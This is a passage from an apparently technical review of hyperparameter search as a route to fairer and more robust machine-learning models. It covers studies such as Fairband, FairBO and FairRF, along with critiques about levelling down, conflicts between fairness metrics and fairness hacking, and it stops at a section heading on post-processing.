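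In *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) trained 10,000 configurations of five algorithms, from logistic regression to neural networks, on each of three datasets. The datasets covered fraudulent applications for bank accounts, school projects at risk of missing their funding targets, and criminal reoffending (COMPAS). At every level of predictive performance, models that performed equally well varied widely in fairness.

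Face recognition shows the same pattern. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) trained 29 network architectures in 355 runs, with different losses, optimizers and learning rates, on two photo collections with gender labels, CelebA and VGGFace2. They counted an error when the photo a network placed closest to a given photo showed a different person. A photo's rank is the number of photos of other people that the network placed closer to it than any photo of the same person. They measured fairness by rank disparity, the difference between the average ranks for men and women. Among runs with an error below 30%, error and rank disparity were weakly correlated, at 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

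The most accurate models on VGGFace2 did have low disparity. Ten of them had an error below 5%, which fits the point that lower error leaves less room for disparity. On CelebA, only three models were that accurate, and low error did not come with low disparity.

### What a search returns

A developer gets only the model that the search selects, not every model in a scatter plot. In 2020, Cruz and colleagues compared Fairband, using its automatic weight, with ordinary Hyperband on four datasets. They gave both methods the same budget and scored the selected models on test data. The table lists the scores out of 100, averaged over 15 runs. The predictive score is the share of fraud caught for the bank applications and precision for the other datasets.

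| Dataset | Predictive score, Hyperband | Predictive score, Fairband | Fairness, Hyperband | Fairness, Fairband |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School projects | 53.4 | 50.0 | 34.7 | 87.3 |
| Adult | 99.4 | 90.1 | 53.3 | 93.9 |
| COMPAS | 82.6 | 79.2 | 24.1 | 41.6 |
| Bank applications | 69.0 | 62.6 | 43.9 | 74.9 |

On average, Fairband raised fairness by 92.9% and lowered the predictive score by 7.3%. The loss on Adult was larger than such percentages suggest, because 99 of every 1,000 people whom Fairband's model selects for the benefit are ineligible, compared with 6 for Hyperband's model. The search space contained a model that gave up only 0.8% of its precision, but the automatic weight favored a fairer, less precise one. On COMPAS, by far the smallest dataset, the selected models were much less fair on test data than on validation data.

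The bank data in the 2021 study covered more than 500,000 applications over six months, about 1% of them fraudulent. Cruz and colleagues tuned models to catch as much fraud as possible while rejecting fewer than 5% of genuine applicants. They measured fairness as the lowest false positive rate of any age group divided by the highest, where a false positive is a genuine applicant whom the bank turns away.

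Hyperband's models caught 68.4% of the fraud with a fairness ratio of 0.35, which means they wrongly rejected people in one age group almost three times as often as people in another. Fairband's models caught 64.0% with a ratio of 0.74. The study's headline result is this 111% gain in fairness for a 6% loss in performance.

Cruz and colleagues estimate that Fairband's models approve 411 more genuine older applicants a month. Their figures imply about 830 fraudulent applications a month, so the lower detection rate lets through about 37 more of them. Both sets of models have a 5% limit on false positives. If both reach it, about as many genuine younger applicants are newly refused an account as older ones are newly approved. The search has then mostly shifted wrongful rejections from older to younger applicants, which may well be what the bank wants.

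The searches that ignored fairness also support the claim that optimizing for accuracy alone leads to unfair models. Random search caught 68.1% of the fraud with a fairness ratio of 0.45, Hyperband caught 68.4% with a ratio of 0.35, and a Bayesian method that learns which hyperparameter values good configurations share caught 68.5% with a ratio of 0.34. The differences in fraud caught are tiny, but fairness fell as detection rose. The gains from scoring fairness did not require a sophisticated algorithm. Random search that gave equal weight to fairness and fraud detection reached a ratio of 0.69 while catching 62.6% of the fraud, and on test data the loss in detection was not statistically significant.

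FairBO gets similar results with a limit in place of a weight. With a limit of 0.05 on the statistical parity gap, it found a good random forest for Adult five times faster than random search. Perrone and colleagues then added limits of 0.05 one at a time, on the false positive, true positive and statistical parity gaps. The selected forests became fairer with each limit and lost relatively little accuracy. But they split their data only into training and validation sets, so all of these figures come from the data that guided the search.

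### Why regularization matters

To find out which settings change the fairness gap, Perrone and colleagues trained 1,000 random configurations for each combination of algorithm and dataset. They then estimated how much of the variation in the statistical parity gap each hyperparameter accounted for. The hyperparameters that control regularization usually mattered most:

- for random forests, the maximum depth of the trees;
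- for boosted trees, either the penalty on large weights or the number of trees;
- for neural networks, the initial learning rate, which limits how closely the network fits the data when the number of training passes is fixed;
- for linear models, the strength of the penalty.

On the Adult dataset, fewer configurations met the fairness limit when the most important hyperparameter was fixed at its default value and only the others were varied. A developer who leaves regularization out of the search therefore loses much of the benefit.

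They explain the effect with a linear model. Such a model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and makes a positive prediction when the total is at least zero. Suppose that the sensitive attribute $S$ is 0 or 1, has a positive weight $w_s$, and is unrelated to the other features. Moving a person from group 0 to group 1 raises the total by $w_s$, so the prediction changes only for people whose total was within $w_s$ of the threshold:

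$$\text{gap}\ \le\ P(-w_s\le w\cdot x<0\mid S=0)$$

If 12% of group 0 have totals spread evenly between −0.4 and 0, a weight of 0.4 on the sensitive attribute allows a gap of up to 0.12, and a weight of 0.1 allows a gap of up to 0.03. Regularization shrinks this weight. It also tends to shrink the weights of features correlated with the sensitive attribute, which contribute to the gap too.

The same reasoning shows how a search can reach a small gap without producing a useful model. As Perrone and colleagues acknowledge, a strong enough penalty pushes all the weights toward zero, so the model makes the same prediction for everyone and every fairness gap disappears. A small gap may therefore mean that the model has stopped relying on the sensitive attribute, or that it has learned very little. These cases can be distinguished only if the search also scores accuracy, and a developer can check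 by comparing the selected model with one that always predicts the most common outcome.

### Comparison with methods designed for fairness

If tuning is as effective as its supporters say, it should perform nearly as well as methods that build fairness into training. Perrone and colleagues tested this on linear models, with a limit of 0.1 on the statistical parity gap and 100 tuning runs for each method. The table gives the validation error of each method's best model within the limit.

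| Method | How it works | Adult | German Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERM | adds a fairness limit to training | 0.164 | 0.185 | 0.285 |
| FairBO | tunes ordinary hyperparameters | 0.175 | 0.196 | 0.307 |
| SMOTE | drops the sensitive attribute and rebalances the data | 0.178 | 0.206 | 0.321 |
| Zafar | adds a fairness limit to training | 0.187 | 0.272 | 0.411 |
| FERM preprocessing | changes the data before training | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.343 |
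| Adversarial debiasing | penalizes a model that reveals the sensitive attribute | 0.237 | 0.227 | 0.327 |

FERM had the lowest error on all three datasets. FairBO came second, a strong result for a method that never changes the training procedure, but some of the other methods were weak. On Adult, adversarial debiasing did no better than a model that always predicts the most common outcome, which has an error of about 0.237. FairBO's lead over SMOTE on Adult was smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The methods that enforce fairness during training also tended to produce smaller gaps than the limit required, which usually reduces accuracy, and the table doesn't account for this.

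Perrone and colleagues also used FairBO to tune the hyperparameters of the Zafar method and adversarial debiasing. Tuning improved both, and FairBO tended to find good settings faster than ordinary Bayesian optimization or random search. Supporters of tuning can therefore recommend it even to developers who prefer a specialized method.

In their two studies, Cruz and colleagues included exponentiated gradient in the search alongside ordinary models. This method trains a series of models with reweighted errors until their combination meets a fairness limit. On Adult, Fairband more often selected an ordinary model, usually a decision tree or a neural network. On the bank applications, it selected boosted trees in every run. However, exponentiated gradient could use only single decision trees, and boosted trees dominated nearly every other kind of model on this task. The result is therefore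 better evidence for searching over several types of model than against exponentiated gradient.

### Searching over architectures, data and pipelines

A search that covers more choices has more chances to find a fair and accurate model. Dooley and colleagues extended their search to the network's architecture. They started from the Dual Path Network, the architecture that did best in their 355 runs, and replaced its repeating block with one that had three positions, each filled by one of nine operations. This gave 729 architectures, which they searched together with the loss, optimizer and learning rate, using ParEGO and Hyperband.

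On CelebA, the best model from the search had a test error of 3.22% and a rank disparity of 1.96, and the models from the search dominated every existing model with an error below 10%. On VGGFace2, the searched model had an error of 3.66% and a disparity of 0.23, compared with 3.56% and 0.27 for the original Dual Path Network, so neither dominates the other. The paper's abstract therefore makes too strong a claim when it says that the searched models dominate all other high-performing architectures on both datasets.

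Dooley and colleagues also applied three standard fairness methods to the existing networks. One flips some training labels of the better-served group, another changes how strictly training separates people's faces in each group, and the third tries to remove sensitive information from the network's features. On VGGFace2, all three raised both the error and the disparity of the Dual Path Network, but two of them lowered both for Swin, a vision transformer.

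The fairness methods were also inconsistent on the models found by the search. Label flipping reduced one model's disparity on CelebA from 2.18 to 0.03 and raised its error from 3.25% to 5.20%. On another model from the same search, it raised the disparity from 1.96 to 4.50 and the error from 3.22% to 12.42%. A developer who combines search with fairness methods should retest every combination, because a method that reduces disparity on one architecture can increase it on another.

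The searched models may be fairer partly because they encode less about gender. Dooley and colleagues trained small classifiers to guess a person's gender from the features in each network's last layer. The classifiers were right 70% of the time for the searched VGGFace2 model and 86% to 91% of the time for Dual Path Networks. The searched models also had smaller gaps by race and by age on two other datasets, although the search had considered only gender. Dooley and colleagues caution that they studied few datasets and that a smaller bias does not by itself justify using face recognition.

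Two studies from 2026 extended the search to the training data. *FairRF* (d'Alosio, Hort and colleagues, 2026) used NSGA-II to tune five hyperparameters of a random forest together with the share of sensitive attribute values to flip in the training data, for instance from man to woman. The search could flip between 10% and 100% of the values. Flipping half of them leaves the attribute with no information, so the forest cannot learn to use it. If all of them are flipped, the forest learns the association backwards and then applies it to people whose values have not been flipped.

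FairRF was compared with 26 baselines in 11 scenarios, each combining a dataset with one or more sensitive attributes. Against ordinary classifiers tuned on unaltered data, it had the smallest statistical parity gap in 7 of the 8 single-attribute scenarios and the smallest equal opportunity gap in 6, although the search did not score the equal opportunity gap. Its average statistical parity gap was 18% smaller than an ordinary random forest's. On Adult with race as the sensitive attribute, the statistical parity gap fell from 0.102 to 0.073 while accuracy rose from 0.841 to 0.855. For gender, the statistical parity gap also fell, but the equal opportunity gap rose from 0.080 to 0.094. Some specialized methods did better on particular metrics. For example, reweighting the training records for logistic regression gave the best combinations of statistical parity and predictive performance.

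Along with these gains, d'Alosio and colleagues report lower precision, lower recall (the share of positive cases found) and a lower F1 score, which combines the two. Some of this drop may be an artifact of how the scores were averaged. For every ordinary random forest, logistic regression and support vector machine in their comparison, recall equals accuracy to three decimal places, which happens when recall is averaged over both outcomes, weighted by how common each one is. FairRF's recall does not equal its accuracy, so its average probably gives the two outcomes equal weight, in which case the figures are not comparable. The Matthews correlation coefficient avoids this problem because it uses all four counts of correct and incorrect predictions. On that measure, FairRF beat the ordinary forest on Adult and COMPAS and lost to it on the bank marketing and medical datasets.

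FairRF is weak evidence that tuning alone can make models fairer, because no experiment separates the effect of tuning from the effect of flipping. D'Alosio and colleagues also write in one passage that the search scores configurations on validation data and in another that it uses test data. If the search used test data, the results are too favorable.

Simões and Correia (2026), in *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, let a genetic algorithm choose the whole pipeline, including which records and features to train on, how to process them, which model to use and how to tune it. They weighted predictive performance at 0.8 and fairness, the average of three gaps, at 0.2. Compared with the same search without the fairness term, the fairness-aware search improved fairness by 14.5% on average, lowered predictive performance by 9.4% and used 35.7% less data. It also chose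 simple models such as logistic regression more often, which fits the finding that regularization reduces gaps.

These averages hide large differences between datasets. On credit card data, the statistical parity gap shrank by 30%, but the share of positive cases the model found fell from 37% to 26%. On Adult, the gap shrank by only 4%, and a metric that compares the groups' error rates at every possible decision threshold got 8% worse. Simões and Correia list nine changes in fairness metrics across the three datasets, averaged over their data splits. The plain mean of these changes is a 10.5% improvement, while the mean of the matching changes in predictive metrics is an 11.5% loss.

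The choice of groups may explain some of the poor results on Adult. Each gap is the difference between the best-treated and worst-treated combinations of age, race and sex. Some combinations contain so few people that a few predictions can produce an extreme rate. The equalized odds gap on Adult was 0.99 without the fairness score and 0.97 with it, close to the maximum of 1, so the search had little chance of improving it.

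### Selecting for robustness

For robustness, the best evidence concerns the length of training, which is also a hyperparameter. Adversarial training makes a model more resistant to attacks by training it on attacked inputs. At each step, the program alters the training images within a set budget to raise the model's loss, then adjusts the model to lower its loss on the altered images:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

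Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\delta$ for the alteration and $\varepsilon$ for the attacker's budget.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that training a model against attacks for too long makes it less robust. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. Its error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. The loss on attacked training images kept falling throughout, so it did not reveal the problem. They found the same effect on three other image datasets, including ImageNet, where the error rate on attacked images rose from a low of 62.7% to 85.5% at the end.

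Early stopping improved robustness about as much as the newer algorithms of the time. Ordinary adversarial training with early stopping had an error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, then a leading method. The developers of TRADES had also stopped early, and when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, its error was 50.6%. They also tried weight penalties and several ways of altering or mixing the training images, and none of these beat early stopping on its own. Extra unlabeled data did beat it at some points in training, but the results varied widely from one pass through the data to the next.

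The 43.2% is optimistic because Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point by looking at the test data. In a separate experiment, they chose it with held-out validation data and got an error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best point in that run. A developer can get nearly all of the benefit without using the test set, provided they also attack the validation images. The robustness in these experiments came from adversarial training, and choosing the stopping point preserved it. The experiments do not show that tuning could make a model robust if it had never trained on attacked images.

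Developers can select configurations by worst-group accuracy in the same way. The earlier model was right for 97% of a group of 900 people and 60% of a group of 100. If a second configuration is right for 92% and 85% of those groups, its overall accuracy is lower, at 91.3% against 93.3%, but its worst-group accuracy is higher, at 85% against 60%. A developer who chooses the second configuration loses two points of overall accuracy and gains 25 points in the smaller group, and needs to know people's groups only in the validation data.

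The drawback is that worst-group accuracy is noisy when the group is small. In a group of 100 people, a measured accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points, compared with less than one point for the overall accuracy. A search that compares many configurations on worst-group accuracy therefore needs far more validation data from small groups than an ordinary search does.

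## The case that added metrics are only more proxies

Studies that favor tuning report smaller fairness gaps or higher robust accuracy. Critics object that these metrics are only proxies, and that a search can improve them while things they don't measure get worse. Noise in small validation sets adds to the problem, but the objection would apply even if developers could measure every score exactly.

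Weerts and colleagues make this argument about fairness in their review of automated machine learning (AutoML), which includes HPO and systems that also choose the type of model and the processing steps. They think developers who add a fairness score to a search can rarely meet its assumptions, which are that they can identify every group at risk and find metrics that reflect all the relevant ethical considerations. Developers often learn which groups a system fails only after it has failed them, and categories such as race and gender are social constructs that are hard to measure. Each metric also carries assumptions about why groups differ and how much an error harms the person affected. The review concludes that fairness cannot be automated, but that the tools still have a use.

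### Levelling down

A parity metric measures whether some rate is equal across groups, regardless of how good or bad that rate is. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone therefore has no fairness gap, even if it has learned nothing, and a search can close a gap by making results worse for the better-off group.

"Levelling down" means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the others. Suppose a hospital uses a model to find patients who will develop cancer, and a hyperparameter search finds two possible replacements. The last column assumes 100 future cancer patients in each of two groups.

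| Model | True positive rate, group a | True positive rate, group b | Gap | Missed cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 60 |
| Configuration H | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 87 |
| Configuration J | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 50 |

A search that scores only the gap selects H, which misses more cancers than the current model in both groups. J would help group b at no cost to group a. Adding error as a second objective does not rule H out. If the hospital screens 1,000 patients and H and J produce the same number of false positives, H's error is 0.037 higher than J's, but its gap is smaller, so both are on the Pareto front. A constrained search that limits the gap to 0.05 rejects J and selects H. A weighted sum selects H whenever the weight on the gap exceeds 0.53.

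Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that a milder form of levelling down is the normal result of looking for the most accurate model with a small gap. Changing the least confident predictions adds the fewest errors, and both groups have such predictions. Suppose that raising group b's true positive rate from 0.60 to 0.70 adds 5 errors, and raising it from 0.70 to 0.80 adds another 15 because more confident predictions have to change. Lowering group a's rate from 0.80 to 0.70 adds 5. Equal rates of 0.70 then add 10 errors and equal rates of 0.80 add 20, so the most accurate model without a gap misses more cancers in group a than before. Mittelstadt and colleagues expect the same outcome when a developer tries many design changes and keeps the most accurate model within a fairness limit, which is how constrained search works.

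Mittelstadt and colleagues tested this on the introductory examples of two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. On the Adult dataset, Fairlearn closed gaps in approval rates and true positive rates by raising the rates for women and lowering them for men. AI Fairness 360 did the same on German Credit, a small dataset of loan applicants. These tests show that part of the gap closed because one group's rates fell, but not that the loss was avoidable. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge this and blame the habit of reporting only the difference between groups, which hides whether anyone gained.

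The results for image classifiers are more troubling. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) applied a range of published fairness methods to networks that label CelebA photographs, with people grouped by gender. Every method lowered accuracy for both the worse-served and the better-served group. All but one also lowered the true positive rate, even though the methods narrowed the equal opportunity gap, which is the difference in that rate between groups.

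Their explanation is that large networks fit their training images almost perfectly, so a fairness method has hardly any gap to correct on the training data. The gap appears on new images because the network generalizes better for one group than for the other. A method that doesn't use held-out data cannot balance those errors, but it can still shrink the gap by making the network worse for everyone. This is strong evidence against judging a model by its gap, but weaker evidence against hyperparameter search, which scores models on held-out data and which Zietlow and colleagues name as a promising way to help the worst-served group.

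Making a group worse off is sometimes defensible. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept it when the group holds an unjustified advantage in something scarce, as when a college cuts lavish funding for men's sports because it cannot fund women's sports equally. They argue that accurate cancer detection is different, since finding a man's tumor takes nothing away from a woman. But that depends on the application. If the hospital can offer only 200 follow-up scans, scanning one patient does displace another. The bank that capped wrongful rejections at 5% in the Fairband study faced a similar choice between older and younger applicants.

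### Scoring the worst-off group

The obvious fix is to measure how well the model serves the worst-off group. Zietlow and colleagues recommend using that group's error rate instead of the difference between groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which set a floor that every group must reach. In the hospital example, either rule selects J, whose lowest true positive rate for any group is 0.70, compared with 0.55 for H. A floor of 0.65 rules out both H and the current model. A developer can add such a floor to a constrained search such as FairBO without changing the algorithm, by constraining the lowest group's rate instead of the gap.

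On real data, the fairness gap can widen even when accuracy improves for the worst-served group. Zietlow and colleagues tested the effect of adding blended images to the training data for classifiers trained on 10,000 CelebA photographs. Accuracy for the worse-served gender rose slightly, from 85.68% to 85.93%, while the equal opportunity gap widened from 23.2 to 25.0 percentage points. A search that minimized the gap would have rejected the model trained with the blended images.

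In another experiment, both scores improved. The researchers split 160,000 photographs into four groups by gender and correct label, and generated extra images only for whichever group was doing worst. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, and the equal opportunity gap fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points. Overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%, so a trade-off between groups remained.

A worst-group score is also a proxy that a search can exploit. As Zietlow and colleagues point out, a model that gives everyone a positive prediction has a true positive rate of 1 in every group. A minimum true positive rate for the worst-off group therefore needs a second constraint, such as a limit on false positives. When a condition is rare, worst-group accuracy can be high for a model that gives everyone a negative prediction. If fewer than 1% of the people in each group have a cancer, a useless model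 that never predicts cancer is over 99% accurate even for the worst-off group.

People also disagree morally about how much equality matters, and no repair to the score removes that disagreement. If one model has true positive rates of 0.95 and 0.70 for two groups and another has 0.69 for both, a worst-group rule selects the unequal pair. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare this with the "levelling down objection" in political philosophy, which holds that if equality were all that mattered, it would be better for everyone to be equally badly off than for some to do better. Few philosophers value only equality, but many give it some weight, and a worst-group score gives it none.

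### When calibration rules out equal error rates

Measuring more definitions of fairness does not settle whether a model is fair, because some of them cannot be met at the same time. Suppose a lender's model gives every applicant either an 80% or a 20% chance of repaying, and the lender approves those with 80%. There are two groups of 100 applicants, and the model is perfectly calibrated in both, so 80% of the high scorers and 20% of the low scorers in each group would repay. But 50 applicants in group a would repay, compared with 32 in group b. The lender therefore approves 40 of the 50 applicants who would repay in group a, but only 16 of the 32 in group b.

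| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 80% | 50 people, 40 repay | 20 people, 16 repay |
| Scored 20% | 50 people, 10 repay | 80 people, 16 repay |
| True positive rate | 40 of 50, or 0.80 | 16 of 32, or 0.50 |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50, or 0.20 | 4 of 68, or 0.06 |

The lender approves 80% of the good payers in group a but only half of those in group b, even though the model is calibrated. A smaller share of group b repays, so fewer of its members score high and a larger share of its good payers are among the low scorers.

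A short calculation shows why the problem is general. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, here the share who would repay, and $v$ the precision, the share of approved applicants who repay. Approved good payers make up $p\cdot\mathrm{TPR}$ of the group, where TPR is the true positive rate. Approved defaulters make up $(1-v)/v$ times as much. Dividing by the share of defaulters, $1-p$, gives the false positive rate:

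$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot\mathrm{TPR}$$

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the precision is 1. *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework for Complex Fairness Objective Landscapes* (Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) credits this impossibility result to 2016 papers by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan and by Chouldechova. In most real problems, base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, so the result applies.

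The lender could still equalize both error rates by treating the same score differently in each group. The most accurate way is to reject about a third of group a's high scorers at random and approve about 8% of group b's low scorers. This would raise the number of wrong decisions from 40 to about 54. The lender would then approve 54% of the good payers in each group, so requiring equal error rates leads to levelling down here, with a gain of four points for group b and a loss of 26 for group a.

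Defenders of multi-objective search can answer that the theorem concerns exact equality. Robertson and colleagues quote a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, who say that the result rules out imposing all the criteria as hard constraints but leaves room for meaningful trade-offs. A search can measure how much calibration a developer gives up for each reduction in the error gap, but that measurement doesn't determine which of the two an applicant is owed.

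### Searching on several fairness metrics at once

Robertson and colleagues built ManyFairHPO to find out how often fairness metrics conflict in practice. They tuned random forests, boosted trees and neural networks on five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, bank marketing and law school admissions. They measured performance with the F1 score and fairness with four metrics. Three of these compare groups, using the statistical parity gap, the equal opportunity gap, and the average of the two gaps in equalized odds. The fourth, a measure of individual fairness, counts people with the same recorded outcome who receive different predictions.

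In one set of searches, the researchers used NSGA-II to optimize the F1 score and a single fairness metric, then evaluated each resulting front on the other fairness metrics. They define the "contrast" between two metrics as the hypervolume lost on one when the search optimizes the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. A contrast of 0.2 is therefore a loss in the quality of a whole front, not a 0.2 increase in a fairness gap.

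The worst conflicts involved individual fairness. For random forests on Adult, its contrast with equal opportunity was 0.337. On the law school data, optimizing for individual fairness worsened equal opportunity by 0.234, equalized odds by 0.202 and statistical parity by 0.182, while optimizing for a group metric worsened individual fairness by about 0.1. The three group metrics did not conflict with one another on the law school data. Which metrics conflicted varied by dataset, so a developer cannot look this up in advance.

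To show how a conflict between metrics affects applicants, Robertson and colleagues compared two law school models with similar error. The model from the individual fairness search accepted 8% of Black applicants and the model from the statistical parity search accepted 13%, which narrowed the gap in acceptance rates between Black and white applicants from 23 percentage points to 18. The researchers warn that the second model admits more unqualified Black students, who may struggle and so seem to confirm the prejudice that their group is less able. Their figures also support a more favorable reading, since qualified applicants account for about three of the five added points.

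On COMPAS, some conflicts were negative. Random forests found by searching on statistical parity scored better on equal opportunity, equalized odds and individual fairness than forests found by searching on those metrics directly, by 0.171, 0.078 and 0.111 respectively. One model caused this. Compared with a slightly more accurate forest, it had smaller gaps in statistical parity (0.04 against 0.07) and equal opportunity (0.01 against 0.02), and it did better on the other two fairness metrics. It achieved this partly by recommending release for more Black defendants who went on to reoffend, since it already did so for many white defendants who reoffended. Its F1 score was also lower, at 0.70 against 0.73. A sceptic can fairly say that even agreement among several metrics doesn't show that a model has become better at its job.

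ManyFairHPO handles conflicts between metrics by searching on all of them together and leaving the choice among them until afterward. With NSGA-III, an evolutionary method designed for many objectives, and 1,000 evaluations per search, the five-objective searches reached nearly the same hypervolume on each pair of F1 score and fairness metric as the searches dedicated to that pair. People then look at the conflicts and assign weights. In a hypothetical admissions case, a university and its diversity committee begin with equal weights on the F1 score and statistical parity, then move some of the weight to individual fairness after they see the comparison above. In these experiments, scoring extra metrics barely worsened the search results and revealed conflicts that a single-metric search would not have shown. The method depends on having a metric for the relevant concern.

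### Biased labels

Metrics that rely on recorded outcomes, such as equalized odds, inherit any bias in the records. Weerts and colleagues distinguish two sources of this bias. Historical bias is an injustice that appears accurately in the data, such as lower hiring rates among people who had less access to good schools. Measurement bias arises when the record differs from the thing it stands for. Their example is a model of reoffending trained on arrests, which cover only some crimes and depend on where the police look.

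Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 300 who reoffend, and nobody is arrested wrongly. Police arrest 180 of the 300 in group a and 270 of the 300 in group b. A model that predicts arrests perfectly has an equalized odds gap of zero on the recorded labels. Measured against actual reoffending, the gap is 0.30, because the model flags 60% of the reoffenders in group a and 90% in group b. More validation data of the same kind would make the developer more confident in the zero without revealing the 0.30 gap.

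Statistical parity does not use recorded outcomes, so it is attractive when the labels are suspect. But a developer who enforces it has to decide how wrong the records are, and Weerts and colleagues advise against enforcing it without carefully studying how the data came about. They suggest that AutoML systems warn users about unequal base rates. In the example, recorded reoffending is 18% in group a and 27% in group b, so a system would warn the user whether the gap came from flawed records or a real difference between the groups. The user could tell which only by knowing about local policing.

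This problem also weakens some of the evidence for tuning. Weerts and colleagues list nine studies of fairness-aware AutoML, of which seven used Adult and six used COMPAS. COMPAS records have the arrest problem. Adult turns income into a yes-or-no label at an arbitrary threshold of $50,000. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) reports from earlier work that this threshold strongly affects how accurate predictions are for certain groups. Weerts and colleagues recommend that researchers who test search algorithms on these datasets state that their work is not fairness research. Such tests still show whether a search can reduce a given metric, but they are poor evidence that anyone would be treated more fairly.

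### Picking the evaluation that looks fair

Because many metrics are defensible, a developer can choose one after seeing the results. The lender in the first example could publish only its false positive gap of 0.05 and leave out the two larger gaps. Simson and colleagues cite other researchers who call this fairness hacking, and show that a developer can do it without changing the metric.

Simson and colleagues predict which low-income Americans under 65 have public health insurance, using census data. They keep one metric throughout, the larger of the two gaps in equalized odds between racial groups, but vary the evaluation. It can compare each racial group separately or merge all minorities into one group, include or exclude small groups, and cover everyone or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles residents or people who are not in the military. These choices give 28 ways to score one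 finished model, and the paper reports that the resulting values can differ vastly.

Merging groups can hide a gap between them. Suppose a model's true positive rate is 0.80 for white people, 0.60 for 100 Black people and 0.90 for 200 Asian people, all of whom have insurance, and its false positive rates are equal. The largest gap between the three groups is 0.30. Merging the Black and Asian groups gives a rate of 0.80, the same as for white people, so the gap disappears. Without writing any dishonest code, a developer who tunes 100 configurations and tries all 28 evaluations on each has 2,800 chances to find a small gap.

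Simson and colleagues propose multiverse analysis as a remedy, a method from psychology, where researchers faced a similar problem with statistical tests. The analyst lists every reasonable choice, computes the score under all combinations and reports the whole distribution. The method can also cover choices made while building the model. For the insurance task, nine such choices, including how to group ages and whether to drop race as an input, give 61,440 combinations.

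An ordinary hyperparameter search cannot replace this analysis. Bayesian optimization spends most of its runs near configurations that already look good, so its records do not represent the full range of outcomes. Random search does not have this bias, so a developer who wants to understand a gap has a reason to use it even where another method would find a better model. A multiverse can also be incomplete, because whoever lists the reasonable choices can leave some out.

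### What the search can still do for experts

Some of the sceptics' objections concern decisions that no metric computed on a model's predictions will capture. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a city that could use machine learning to detect welfare fraud or to find people who are entitled to welfare and have not applied. A search could equalize the fraud detector's errors across groups, but the other project would never be among its options. In court, the judge decides what happens to a defendant, whatever the risk model predicts. Making wrong predictions less harmful, for instance by sending defendants to a community program instead of jail, may also help more than reducing their number.

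Automating the search may make developers less likely to notice any of this. People tend to trust automated output even when they have evidence against it, a tendency known as automation bias. A developer may assume that a system advertised as fair has found the right objective as well as the best model. Weerts and colleagues therefore want AutoML systems to deliberately make users stop and question a result.

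They defend the tools by comparing them with what a developer would otherwise do. An ordinary search also needs a metric, and a developer who measures only accuracy has made a choice about fairness without examining it. They write that using a limited fairness metric will often be better than ignoring fairness entirely. A fast search lets experts try a definition of fairness, see what it does to each group and revise it, and leaves them more time to talk to the people affected and check the data.

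This reply answers the charge that optimizing a proxy is worthless, but only if someone does the work that the tool is supposed to free time for. Weerts and colleagues offer no evidence that developers do this work, and say that little is known about how people use AutoML systems. A company that runs FairBO once, meets its fairness limit and ships the model would get the benefits of the search and all the risks that the critics describe. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly regard parity gaps as a helpful warning that a system may be harming some group, but object to using them to decide which model to deploy. They see levelling down as an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

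## The case for fixing fairness and calibration after the search

Tuning for fairness means searching for a model that is both accurate and fair. Some researchers would instead search only for the best predictor, then adjust the fairness gap or correct the probabilities in a later step that needs no retraining. If that works as well, a search that also scores the gap uses training runs on a problem that the later step could solve in minutes.

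### A threshold for each group

Most classifiers produce a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016 to keep the score and give each group its own threshold. Suppose a lender's model gives calibrated scores to 100 applicants from each of two groups:

| Score | Group a: applicants | Group a: would repay | Group b: applicants | Group b: would repay |
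|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 27 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 30 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 40 | 4 |

The most accurate rule approves everyone with a score above 0.5 and gets 75% of decisions right. But it approves 82% of the applicants who would repay in group a and only 57% in group b. If the lender lowers the cutoff for group b to 0.4, it accepts 30 more people, of whom 12 repay and 18 default. Accuracy falls to 72%, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 0.25 to 0.07 in true positive rate and from 0.19 to 0.10 in false positive rate.

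The lender can get closer to equal rates by approving a random 77% of those 30 people. This eliminates the true positive gap, leaves a false positive gap of 0.03 and lowers accuracy by 2.3 points instead of 3. Making both rates exactly equal usually requires some randomness of this kind.

Two theoretical results suggest that adjusting thresholds is enough. Hardt and colleagues proved that if a score is close to the best possible prediction from the available data, adjusting its thresholds gives a model close to the best possible one with equal error rates. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites a proof that the optimal rules under statistical parity, equal true positive rates or equal false positive rates are always group-specific thresholds.

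### Unprocessing

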